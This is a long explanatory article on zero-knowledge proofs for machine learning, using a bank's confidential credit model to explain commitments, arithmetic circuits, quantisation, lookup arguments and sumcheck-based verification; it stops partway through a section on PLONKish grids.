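# Zero-knowledge proofs for machine-learning outputs, explanations and compliance audits

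## What can a zero-knowledge proof show about a model that stays hidden?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers devised it in the 1980s for statements about numbers and graphs. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to machine learning, where the statement is about what a model computed and the secret is usually the model.

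Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a confidential model and refuses one, citing low income and a short credit history. The applicant wants to know that the refusal and the stated reasons both came from the model the bank says it uses. An auditor who approved a model in the spring wants to know that the bank was still using it in the autumn. The bank does not want to show either of them the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's outputs, because they cost money to produce and a competitor could copy them. It can instead give each of them a zero-knowledge proof, which they can check without seeing the weights.

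A zero-knowledge proof can show that a bank carried out a stated computation on a loan application, but not that the result is right about the world. If the application form records the wrong income, or if the model learned from decades of discriminatory lending, the bank can still produce a valid proof that the model returned "refuse".

### Swapping one model for another

The applicant and the auditor have reason to worry because secrecy makes it easy to substitute models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a paper on proving explanations, describes several ways to do it. A model owner can compute predictions with one model and explanations with another, switch models for particular inputs, or pass an audit with one model and then put a different one into service. The bank also has a motive, since an honest explanation might help a refused applicant prove discrimination in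 court. The bank would rather give an explanation that nobody can contest.

Without cryptography, the applicant has little evidence to work with. One proposed remedy is to collect many predictions with their explanations and check them for contradictions, but a single applicant has only one refusal. Yadav and colleagues also object that this approach puts the whole burden of proof on the customer. An auditor with legal powers is better placed and can perhaps demand the weights, but inspecting them does not show that the same model scored a given applicant.

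### Prover, verifier and three guarantees

The prover, here the bank, holds the secret and produces the proof. The verifier, who may be the applicant, the auditor or a regulator, checks the proof. The statement is the exact public claim being proved, and the witness is the secret information that makes it true. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a key in RSA, a common signature scheme. The public key includes a number N that everyone can see. The statement is that N is valid, and the witness is the two secret primes whose product is N. With toy numbers, N could be 3,233 and the witness 53 and 61. For the bank, the statement is that the model gave this score to this application, and the witness is the model's weights.

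A zero-knowledge proof must satisfy three conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a malicious prover with a false statement has "only a negligible chance" of success, as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), an international standard on using these proofs for privacy, puts it. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that it exists and makes the statement true, however much the verifier departs from the agreed procedure.

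It is not obvious that anything could meet all three conditions. The standard demonstration concerns graphs, that is, sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and for large graphs the renaming can be hard to find. Suppose the prover knows a renaming between graphs A and B and wants to convince the verifier that one exists, without giving it away. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), give this procedure:

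1. The prover scrambles the names of the points of B at random and sends the resulting graph, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for the renaming that turns either A into H or B into H.
3. The prover sends the renaming asked for, and the verifier checks it.

A prover who knows how A and B correspond can answer both questions. If A and B do not correspond, H can match at most one of them, so a cheat fails at least half the time in each round. The chance that a cheat passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

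The verifier has seen only random scramblings of graphs that were already public. Anyone could have produced the same record alone by choosing the question first and then scrambling the matching graph. Goldreich and colleagues base their definition on this observation. A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, called a simulator, can, without talking to the prover, produce conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. For the graph procedure, the simulator guesses the coin toss and discards wrong guesses, so it needs two attempts per round on average.

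Measuring knowledge this way goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They compared the verifier to a reporter who telephones a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have typed out the same conversation at home, the call revealed nothing. They also dropped the assumption that a proof can be written down in a book, and allowed questions, answers, coin tosses and a tiny probability of error.

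Their main example was a problem in number theory. Goldreich and colleagues, who first presented their work in 1986, showed that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on them. NP is the class of statements that anyone can check quickly once they have the witness. Claims about a model's output belong to NP because someone with the weights could rerun the model and compare the results. A bank can therefore, in principle, prove its scores in zero knowledge.

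Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, estimates that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations, and says that work in the preceding decade brought general-purpose proofs into practical range. Many of the newer systems use zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that the prover sends in a single message. The A stands for "argument", which is slightly weaker than a proof because a convincing argument for a false statement may exist, though finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power. Practitioners mostly call both "proofs".

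### Fields, hashes and commitments

All the arithmetic in such a proof takes place in a finite field, the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results wrapping round at p as hours do on a clock. If p is 17, then 9 + 12 = 4, because 21 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17, and 5 × 7 = 1, because 35 leaves a remainder of 1. Since p is prime, every number except 0 can be multiplied by some number in the field to give 1. This makes division possible, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 7. Field arithmetic is exact and gives everyone the same answer, whereas ordinary computer arithmetic rounds fractions, and two machines can round differently.

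A toy credit scorer has two weights, 3 and 5. An applicant with feature values 4 and 2 gets the score 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. Modulo 17, that score would become 5, which is one reason real systems use far larger primes, often around 250 bits long.

The next ingredient is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Computing the string is quick, but it is infeasible to recover an unguessable input from the string or to find two inputs that give the same string. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Changing a single weight in a model file would change its hash just as completely.

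A Merkle tree uses repeated hashing to commit the owner of a large collection of data to its contents with one short string. The owner can later reveal any single piece and prove that it belongs to the collection. Suppose the bank splits its model file into four blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and hashes those two results into one string, the root. To show that the third block belongs to the file, the bank reveals that block, the hash of the fourth, and the joint hash of the first two. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the original. With about a million blocks, the bank would need to supply only 20 hashes. The same method works for a training set or a log of decisions.

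A root or a plain hash is almost a commitment, which is a short public string that fixes a secret value without revealing it. A commitment has to be binding, so that the bank cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the value. A plain hash is binding but not always hiding. If the bank publishes the hash of its cut-off score, and everyone knows that the cut-off is a whole number between 300 and 850, an applicant can hash all 551 candidates and see which one matches. The bank can prevent this by hashing the cut-off together with a long random string that it keeps secret. The commitment is still binding, since opening it to another cut-off would require finding two inputs with the same hash. No scheme can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so at least one of the two properties always depends on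 some problem being too hard to solve in practice.

### The claim that the bank proves

With these pieces the bank can publish a commitment to its weights before the first application arrives, and attach to each decision a proof of a statement of this form:

*There is a secret w, matching this commitment, such that C(x, w) = y.*

Here x is the application, y is the score, w is the set of weights, and C is the model's computation written as an arithmetic circuit, meaning additions and multiplications in the field. The bank proves that it has the weights it committed to and that running the model with them on this application gives this score. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the core of this as an equation in which the model's output minus the claimed output must equal zero. The verifier sees x, y, the commitment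 and C, so the model's architecture is public, as it is in the protocol of Yadav and colleagues, and only the weights are secret.

Without the commitment, the proof would show very little. Suppose the bank in the toy example wants to report a score of 10 to the applicant with features 4 and 2, whose true score is 22. It could pick new weights, 1 and 3, since 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, and then truthfully prove that there are weights which give 10. Some set of weights gives almost any score. Once the bank has committed to its original weights, 3 and 5, it can no longer substitute others.

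The words "there is" make the statement too weak. A model with ten thousand 32-bit weights takes up 320,000 bits, while a commitment may have 256, so vast numbers of different weight settings must share any given commitment. Some of them will produce whatever score the bank wants, even though nobody could find them, so the statement is almost always true if taken literally. Thaler makes the same point about passwords. If every string is the hash of something, proving that a matching password exists is pointless, and the prover has to show that she knows one. Proof systems for machine learning therefore need a stronger property, knowledge soundness. Roughly, this means that if a prover can convince the verifier, an efficient procedure with full control over the prover's program could extract a valid witness from it. The formula should be read as "the bank knows a secret w", and the only weights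 it can feasibly know that match the commitment are the ones it started with.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the outputs already reveal, but the outputs may reveal a lot, especially if the model is small. If the toy scorer returns 22 for the features 4 and 2, and 8 for the features 1 and 1, two applicants who share their features and scores can solve two equations and recover both weights. Yadav and colleagues therefore guarantee only that their protocol leaks nothing about the weights beyond what predictions and explanations would leak without it.

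By changing what C computes and what counts as secret, a model owner can prove quite different things. Four kinds of statement cover most of the field:

- This output came from the committed model. It is the claim about the applicant's score, and Peng and colleagues call it verifiable inference.
- This explanation was computed correctly. C now contains the explanation method as well as the model, and y includes the reasons that the bank gave.
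- The committed model has this measured property, such as 91% accuracy on an agreed test set, or approval rates for men and women that differ by less than some margin. An auditor would mostly want this one.
- The model was trained in this way, on this committed dataset, by this procedure.

Proofs of explanations are the newest kind. Peng and colleagues sort the literature from June 2017 to August 2025 into training, testing and inference, with no separate category for explanations. Yadav and colleagues believe their work was the first to identify the need for such proofs.

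Proofs of training cover how a model was trained, which the other statements take for granted. A bank could deliberately train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, commit to it, and then give valid proofs of every score and explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot prevent this and point to proofs of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines what such a proof must guarantee for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model out of many small decision trees. Whoever produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated training procedure derives from it, and the verifier learns nothing about either beyond their commitments. The witness therefore includes the dataset as well as the weights. Such a proof rules out a doctored training procedure, but a bank could still produce a valid one for a model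 trained on biased lending records.

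## How is a model written as an arithmetic circuit?

To prove the statement C(x, w) = y, the bank needs the model as an arithmetic circuit, C, made of additions and multiplications in a finite field. Trained models contain fractions, comparisons, exponentials and square roots, which a compiler must first replace with field arithmetic.

The circuit only has to check the model's computation. The bank runs its model, records every intermediate value, and proves that the recorded values satisfy a list of equations, called constraints. For example, the constraint 7 × 13 = 91 is enough to show that 91 divided by 7 is 13. The intermediate values belong to the witness, so the verifier never sees them. If the list omits a necessary constraint, another set of values may also satisfy every equation, and a dishonest prover could use it to claim an output that the model never produced.

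*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two common formats for the list of constraints. In a rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS, each constraint requires the product of two weighted sums of the values to equal a third weighted sum. In the PLONKish format, the compiler writes the values into a large grid. A constraint can require a polynomial equation to hold within a row, two cells to be equal, or a group of cells to appear in a fixed table. General-purpose compilers for machine learning use PLONKish grids because the tables make non-linear functions efficient to prove.

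### Exporting the model

The open-source compiler EZKL starts from a file in ONNX, a standard format that stores a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication. According to EZKL's *Setup* guide, the developer then generates a settings file, can calibrate it to favour either accuracy or low resource use, compiles the graph into a circuit, and creates a proving key and a verifying key.

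The circuit has a fixed size, so the developer has to choose the shape of the input when writing the model as a circuit. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that unrolls all loops and branches and needs language-model inputs of a fixed length. A credit scorer that always reads the same twenty fields already has a fixed input shape.

### Turning fractions into integers

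A field has no fractions in the everyday sense, so the compiler quantises the model. It multiplies every weight and every activation (a value passed between layers) by a scale and rounds the result to an integer. At scale 16, a weight of 0.7 becomes 11, since 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, and an input of 1.5 becomes 24. Their product is 264. This number carries the scale twice, so it stands for 264/256, or about 1.03, and the circuit has to divide it by 16 before the next step. The prover supplies a quotient of 16 and a remainder of 8, and the constraints are:

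264 = 16 × 16 + 8, with the remainder between 0 and 15.

The quotient, 16, stands for 1.0, while the true product is 1.05. Rounding the weight lost about 0.02, and dropping the remainder lost about 0.03. The limit on the remainder is essential because without it a dishonest prover could write 264 = 10 × 16 + 104 and use 10 as the quotient instead of 16. Chen and colleagues round to the nearest integer, which here gives 17, or 1.06, and is closer to the true product.

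Small losses like these add up. If a neuron multiplies 100 pairs of numbers and drops the remainder each time, it can lose up to 100 × 15/256, or nearly 6. A compiler can avoid most of this loss by adding the products first and rescaling the total once, which loses less than 1/16. Errors also pass from layer to layer, where later weights can enlarge them or other values can make them negligible. In *NanoZK*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) measured this build-up in a 12-layer language model after replacing the non-linear functions with approximations suitable for a proof. The typical error roughly tripled, from 0.00005 with one layer approximated to 0.00014 with all twelve.

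The proof therefore applies to the quantised model, whose answers can differ from the original's. If the bank in the example approved anyone scoring above 1.02, it would approve this applicant using the original model's score of 1.05 but refuse them using the quantised model's score of 1.0. The bank can avoid this mismatch by using the quantised model for its real decisions. An auditor should then measure accuracy and fairness on that version too.

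Quantisation barely affects the accuracy of image classifiers. Chen and colleagues found no change on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and changes of 0.01 percentage points on two larger networks. Language models are more sensitive to it. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, quantised nine of them and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Storing the weights in 8 bits and the activations in 16 raised perplexity by no more than about 20%. Storing the activations in 8 bits and the weights in 16 raised it more than tenfold for most models, and most needed 12- or 14-bit activations to come close to the original perplexity. This is probably because the scale has to cover the largest activation, so a single outlier makes the steps coarse for all the others.

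Ordinary quantisation software can choose a new scale for each input. Yoon and colleagues point out that a circuit needs scales fixed in advance, because rules that change with the input make proofs require much more computation. The bank therefore picks its scales from sample data and relies on real applications being similar.

A proof could instead cover the floating-point arithmetic that computers normally use, but each operation would then need extra constraints for exponents and rounding. For the matrix products in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model, Yoon and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 1,200 times as long as proving integer arithmetic. Once the model uses integers, reducing the number of bits further saves little time. In their tests on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, proofs with 8-bit and 16-bit values took about the same time because the number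 of operations was the same.

### One neuron, modulo 97

A neuron with weights 3 and −2, a bias of 1, and inputs 2 and 5 has a weighted sum of 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 + 1 = −3. In the integers modulo 97, −2 becomes 95 and −3 becomes 94. The arithmetic still works, since 3 × 2 + 95 × 5 + 1 = 482, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97.

The neuron then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output should be 0, but a field has no order, and nothing in the equations marks 94 as negative. The prover therefore supplies two more secret values, a sign bit b and a magnitude m. With z for the weighted sum and y for the output, the constraints are:

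- b × (b − 1) = 0, so b is either 0 or 1.
- z = (1 − 2b) × m, so z is m when b is 0 and −m when b is 1.
- y = (1 − b) × m, so the output is m when b is 0, and otherwise 0.
- m is less than 32.

An honest prover sets b = 1 and m = 3. Then z = −3, which is 94, and y = 0.

Without the last constraint, a cheating prover could set b = 0 and m = 94. The three equations would still hold, but the neuron would output 94 instead of 0. That constraint, called a range check, prevents this by requiring m to be less than 32. One way to write it as equations is to have the prover split m into five bits, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and constrain each bit to be 0 or 1. The bits can add up to 3 (1 + 2) but not to 94, because their maximum sum is 31.

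A limit of 32 works because positive values, which run from 1 to 31, don't overlap with negative ones, which run from 66 to 96. But the range check cannot detect that a sum has wrapped round the field. A true sum of 100 would become 3 and be accepted. The compiler must limit weights and inputs to prevent this, which is easy in a 250-bit field and harder in the 31-bit fields that some newer systems use for speed. Yoon and colleagues note that multiplying two integers wider than 16 bits can overflow such a field. The prover must then spread each value over several field elements, which sharply increases the computation needed.

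Other comparisons work the same way. To prove that c is the larger of a and b, Chen and colleagues require (c − a) × (c − b) = 0, which makes c equal to one of them. They also use range checks to show that neither c − a nor c − b is negative.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A layer of neurons multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs. Writing every multiplication as a constraint works for small models, but multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices would require a billion constraints. Compiling large networks into general-purpose circuits takes a prohibitive amount of memory, according to *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026).

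Chen and colleagues use a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The prover multiplies the matrices outside the circuit, and the circuit checks the product with a random vector. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), A has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims their product B has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With the random vector r = (1, 10), multiplying A by r gives (65, 87), and multiplying W by that result gives (239, 543). Multiplying B by r also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553 instead of 543, and the check would have failed.

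The prover must commit to B before learning r. A prover who knew r in advance could change the bottom row to (53, 49), since 53 + 490 is also 543. With an unpredictable r from a large field, a false product almost never passes the test. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, it takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) checks the multiplication of inputs by weights by turning the matrices into polynomials and comparing them at a random point. For an a × n input matrix and an n × b weight matrix, this reduces the number of constraints from about anb to about an + nb. The part that depends only on the weights can be reused across inputs.

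### Looking up what arithmetic cannot express

Exponentials and square roots are harder to write as additions and multiplications. Polynomials can approximate them, but use many multiplications and produce very large intermediate numbers. Zhaohui Wang compared a degree-7 polynomial with a table of precomputed answers for GELU, a smooth version of ReLU used in GPT-2. For one block of a language model, the table needed 262,144 lookups and the polynomial needed about 1.8 million multiplications.

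A lookup argument proves that a pair of input and output values appears in such a table. The table has to be public. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a system for proving how a language model was trained, points out that a prover who could choose the table could also choose the function.

Many lookup arguments rest on counting. Suppose the table holds 1, 2 and 3, and the circuit has looked up 2, 2 and 3. The prover declares that it used the three entries 0, 2 and 1 times. The proof then compares two sums at a random number r:

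1/(r − 2) + 1/(r − 2) + 1/(r − 3) = 0/(r − 1) + 2/(r − 2) + 1/(r − 3)

If the prover had used a 5, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(r − 5), and no counts on the right could balance it, except at a few values of r. For a table of pairs, the prover first uses another random value to combine each input and output into one number. The prover's work grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table, because the left side has a term for each lookup and the right side has one for each table entry.

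Softmax shows how the pieces fit together. Language models use it to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A single table covering every possible list would be impossibly large, so the circuit works in steps. Take the scores 2, 1 and 0, at scale 16:

1. Subtract the largest score from each, giving 0, −1 and −2. This does not change the final weights. As *ZKTorch* (2025), another compiler, explains, it keeps the exponentials small enough for the table.
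2. Look up the exponentials, which are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. At scale 16 they become 16, 6 and 2.
3. Add them up, giving 24.
4. Divide each by the total. Plain integer division would turn all three into 0, so Chen and colleagues multiply by the scale first. Then 256/24, 96/24 and 32/24 round to 11, 4 and 1.

The results stand for 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, while the exact weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A real system would use a much finer scale.

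Normalisation is the other step that is awkward to write as a circuit. RMSNorm, which many language models apply before each block, divides a list of activations by the square root of their mean square. Most systems look up the inverse square root in a table. Yunxiao Wang instead has the prover supply a whole number R and prove that R² is no larger than the mean square and that (R + 1)² exceeds it. For a mean square of 27, only R = 5 passes, because 27 lies between 25 and 36.

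Yoon and colleagues traced severe failures in several larger models to that table. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, the inputs to one RMSNorm step ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A table with 65,536 entries spread evenly over this range has steps of about 1, so 66% of the inputs rounded to 0, and the model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. With a table of 16.8 million entries for RMSNorm alone, perplexity returned to normal.

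Zhaohui Wang reported that lookup tables changed perplexity by less than one part in 10,000, mostly in tests on versions of GPT-2. The RMSNorm table in that work stops at 64, a thousandth of the range required for Qwen. Results on small models are therefore weak evidence that a circuit will preserve a larger model's performance, and the bank should test the circuit for its own model.

Up to a certain size, enlarging a table adds little proving time. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two tables for GPT-2 from 256 entries to 65,536, proving took about as long as before. At 16.8 million entries, it took about 2.6 times as long because the table had become the bottleneck.

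There are several ways to keep tables small. Zhaohui Wang stores 1,024 points of the exponential, and the circuit interpolates linearly between them. *zkLLMPoT* splits the exponent into digits. Since e⁻³⁷ = e⁻³⁰ × e⁻⁷, two tables of ten entries can replace one of a hundred. *TeleSparse* (2025) adjusts the network so that its activations fall in a narrower range. Combined with sparsification, which sets many weights to 0, this cut the prover's memory use by 67% and proving time by 46%, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

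### Where the work goes

In ordinary inference, nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For each token (a short piece of text that a language model processes), a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 16.8 million multiplications, then applies its activation function only 4,096 times.

With the random test, checking a matrix product takes less computation than calculating it, but non-linear steps take more work to prove than to run. A processor can apply ReLU with almost no work. In the example modulo 97, however, ReLU needed nine constraints, including those for the five bits and the equation that adds them up, while the weighted sum needed one. Every rescaling also needs its own range check.

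Much recent research has therefore gone into proving the non-linear part more efficiently. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, made these proofs 50 to 179 times faster than in earlier work. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, merged constraints to reduce the computation these proofs need for language models.

Non-linear steps do not always take up most of the proving time, because the split depends on how well the proof system handles each part. Zhaohui Wang's circuit writes out each multiplication in the attention step, where a language model relates tokens to one another, and the matrix products there take up most of the time. In Yoon and colleagues' GPT-2 proofs, the tables for GELU and the exponential accounted for only about 1% of proving time when they had 65,536 entries.

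### Decision trees

Many credit-scoring models are decision trees, which apply a series of tests such as "is income below 30,000?" and end at a leaf that holds the score. Evaluating a tree requires no matrix products or exponentials, and if incomes and thresholds are whole numbers, quantisation does not change them.

The bank only needs to prove the path that the applicant took through the tree. It can commit to the nodes with a Merkle tree, then show for each node on the path that it belongs to the committed model, that the comparison result is correct, and that the next node is the correct child. To prove that an income of 28,000 is below 30,000, the circuit computes 30,000 − 28,000 − 1 = 1,999 and applies a range check for non-negative numbers, which 1,999 passes. If the income were 31,000, the result would be −1,001, which becomes a huge number in a large field and fails the check. The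 circuit also has to hide which feature each node tests, for instance by using a lookup into the list of the applicant's features.

A decision tree with eight tests on every path has 255 test nodes, but the proof covers only the eight on the path the input follows. For a model built from many trees, such as one made by XGBoost, the proof must cover one path per tree and the final sum.

### How compilers improved

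Early systems handled a narrow range of models. vCNN (2020) and ZEN (2021) could encode the matrix products, pooling and ReLU of convolutional networks, which mainly process images. According to the comparison by Chen and colleagues, neither supported softmax, so they could not encode language models. Systems of that period commonly proved ReLU by splitting each number into bits, as in the neuron above.

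ZKML, the compiler that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, supports 43 kinds of layer and can choose between several encodings of the same operation. The best choice depends on the rest of the circuit. If a nearly full grid of about a million rows needs one ReLU, splitting it into bits with existing constraints adds 32 rows and is the most efficient option. If the model needs 262,144 ReLUs, the same method takes about 8 million rows, and a lookup table may be better. ZKML estimates the resources needed for many layouts and picks the most efficient one. When its developers allowed only one version of each operation, proving took up to 24 times as long.

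By 2026, researchers were also removing redundant constraints that compilers add. Compilers such as ezkl and ZKML build each operation from a self-contained template with its own range checks, even where a neighbouring operation already guarantees the same thing. Xue and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes these duplicates, which removed 25.5% of constraints on average and up to 48.7%.

Deleting redundant checks safely is difficult. Suppose that x + y = 10 and that separate checks keep x and y between 0 and 10. Either check is redundant as long as the other remains, but if both were deleted, a prover could use x = −5 and y = 15. The tool therefore deletes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it.

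*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps non-polynomial functions out of the circuit. It uses a modified language model in which everything except the normalisation factors is polynomial, and supplies those factors as public inputs. This simplifies the circuit, but the proof no longer shows that the factors are correct, so someone has to check them separately.

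### Choosing what stays secret

Finally, the developer marks each part of the circuit as public or private. In ezkl, the developer can set this for the input, the weights and the output. EZKL's *Visibility* guide explains the options with a model that computes cx + y, where the weight c is 3. By default, the input and weights are private and the output is public. The prover then shows only that it knows some c, x and y that give the stated output, so the bank can swap weights as freely as it could without a commitment.

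The bank has two main ways to tie the proof to particular weights. It can mark the weights as fixed, which builds them into the circuit when the keys are created. The verifier does not see them, but the bank needs a new verification key whenever it updates the model. Or it can mark the weights as hashed, so that each proof contains their hash, which the verifier compares with the one the bank published earlier. The bank then only has to publish a new hash when it updates the model, but proofs take longer to make.

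Hashes can also connect a proof to data from another source. A credit bureau could sign the hash of an applicant's record, and the bank could prove that it scored a record with that hash. The applicant would then know that the bank used the bureau's record unaltered.

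## How does a verifier check the circuit without rerunning the model?

To show that it has a set of values satisfying every constraint in the circuit, the bank can use a proof system, which turns the computation into claims about polynomials and tests those claims at random points. This avoids two problems with sending the applicant all the values. Sending them would reveal the weights, and checking them would take about as much computation as running the model.

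### Catching an error at a random point

Chen and colleagues run Freivalds' test for matrix products inside the circuit, and the test shows why random points work. In the earlier example, W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), A has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product B has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The test compares W(Ar) with Br for a random vector r.

A wrong product passes only if its errors cancel when multiplied by r. In the false bottom row (53, 49), the first entry is 10 too high and the second is 1 too low, so the row passes whenever the second entry of r is ten times the first, as in (1, 10). In a field with p elements, only one in p vectors meets this condition. The 1/p limit applies to any wrong product because, once the other entries of r are set, at most one value of the remaining entry makes the errors cancel. With a random r, a wrong product passes with probability at most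 1/p, which is about one in two billion for a 31-bit field and one in 10⁷⁵ for a 250-bit field.

Polynomials extend this idea to other computations. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d points. If a prover encodes a million values as a polynomial and gets one of them wrong, the result differs from the correct polynomial almost everywhere, so checking a single random point will almost certainly expose the error.

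Freivalds' test still requires someone to read all three matrices. An applicant can't do that if the weights are secret, and a model with many layers produces a new matrix at every step.

### Sumcheck, round by round

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1990, lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a long sum without the verifier adding it up. The simplest matrix product multiplies one row by one column, as in a neuron with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and inputs 5, 6, 7, 8. The prover claims that the weighted sum is 70.

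Number the four positions in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and let a and b be the two digits. The formula w(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b then gives the weight at each position, and x(a, b) = 5 + 2a + b gives the input. Every table of numbers has exactly one such formula in which no variable is squared, known as its multilinear extension. The formulas also have values when a and b are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol depends on these:

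1. The prover adds the products w × x for b = 0 and b = 1, leaving a as a variable, and sends the result: 17 + 28a + 8a².
2. The verifier checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 17 and 53, add up to 70. It then picks a random a, say 3, where the polynomial equals 173.
3. The prover fixes a at 3 and sends the product as a polynomial in b: 77 + 18b + b².
4. The verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 77 and 96, add up to 173. It picks a random b, say 2, where the polynomial equals 117.
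5. The verifier obtains w(3, 2) = 9 and x(3, 2) = 13, and checks that 9 × 13 = 117.

Suppose the prover claims 71 instead. The true first polynomial adds up to 70, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 17 + 29a + 8a². At a = 3 this gives 176 instead of 173, so the prover now has to defend a second false claim. The verifier accepts a false claim only if, in some round, the false polynomial and the true one agree at the verifier's random point. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the chance is at most 2/p in each round.

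Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 products needs ten rounds. The prover sends three numbers in each round, and the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 20/p.

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives a version of this check for whole matrices. The verifier picks two random numbers and uses them to combine the rows of W into one row and the columns of A into one column. With the numbers 2 and 3, the combined row is twice the second row of W minus the first, or (5, 6). The combined column is three times the second column of A minus twice the first, or (8, 10). Combining B in both directions gives 100, which equals 5 × 8 + 6 × 10. If the 50 in B were 51, the result would be 106 and would not match. The two parties therefore only need to check one weighted sum, which they do as above.

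When the sumcheck protocol is used to check the product of two n × n matrices, the prover's extra work grows only with n², while ordinary multiplication takes n³ steps. Freivalds' test adds just as little work for the prover, but Thaler found sumcheck much better suited to computations that multiply matrices repeatedly, because the verifier does not have to receive the intermediate matrices.

### Chaining the layers together

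In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how to check a whole circuit this way, using a protocol now known as GKR that works backwards from the output. After the sumcheck for the last layer, the verifier needs the value of that layer's weight polynomial at a random point and the value of the polynomial that encodes the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover supplies the second value and the two parties run another sumcheck to test it. They continue until they reach the circuit's input, the application form, which the verifier has.

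If a layer's values feed into two later steps, the verifier has two claims about the same polynomial and merges them using another random number. At the end, one claim remains about each weight matrix.

The verifier's work grows roughly with the input size plus the product of the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit size. For a circuit with a billion operations in 100 layers, that product is in the thousands. The prover was the bottleneck, because a naive GKR prover needs at least S³ steps for a circuit with S operations. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to about S log S, and Thaler reduced it to a constant multiple of S for circuits with regular wiring. In tests on matrix multiplication and on counting distinct items in a data stream, Thaler's prover was 200 to 250 times faster than its predecessor and less than ten times slower than evaluating the circuit without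 a proof.

Wiring is regular when the connections between operations follow a simple pattern, as they mostly do in neural networks. For irregular circuits, the verifier first has to process the wiring, which takes a lot of computation. Thaler also gave a protocol for running one irregular computation on many separate inputs, in which the verifier processes the wiring of only one copy. A bank that scores 10,000 applications with the same model is likewise running one computation on many inputs.

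Checking can still take a lot of computation when the public data is large, because the verifier has to evaluate the polynomials that encode it. Liang and colleagues' protocol for language models hands this work to a separate computer, so the result is reliable only if that computer and the prover do not collude.

### Checking a grid of constraints

The PLONKish grids that ezkl and ZKML produce contain many small constraints instead of a few large sums. Here the prover turns each column into a polynomial. Suppose a grid has two rows, 2 × 5 = 10 and 3 × 4 = 12, and numbers them x = 1 and x = 2. The three columns become

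a(x) = x + 1, b(x) = 6 − x and c(x) = 2x + 8.

The constraint a × b = c holds in both rows if a(x)b(x) − c(x) is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, which means that (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it. Here the quotient is −1, so a(x)b(x) − c(x) should equal −1 × (x − 1)(x − 2). The prover commits to the columns and the quotient, and then the verifier picks a random x, say 10. At that point a, b and c are 11, −4 and 28, so the left side is 11 × (−4) − 28 = −72. The right side is −1 × 9 × 8, which is also −72.

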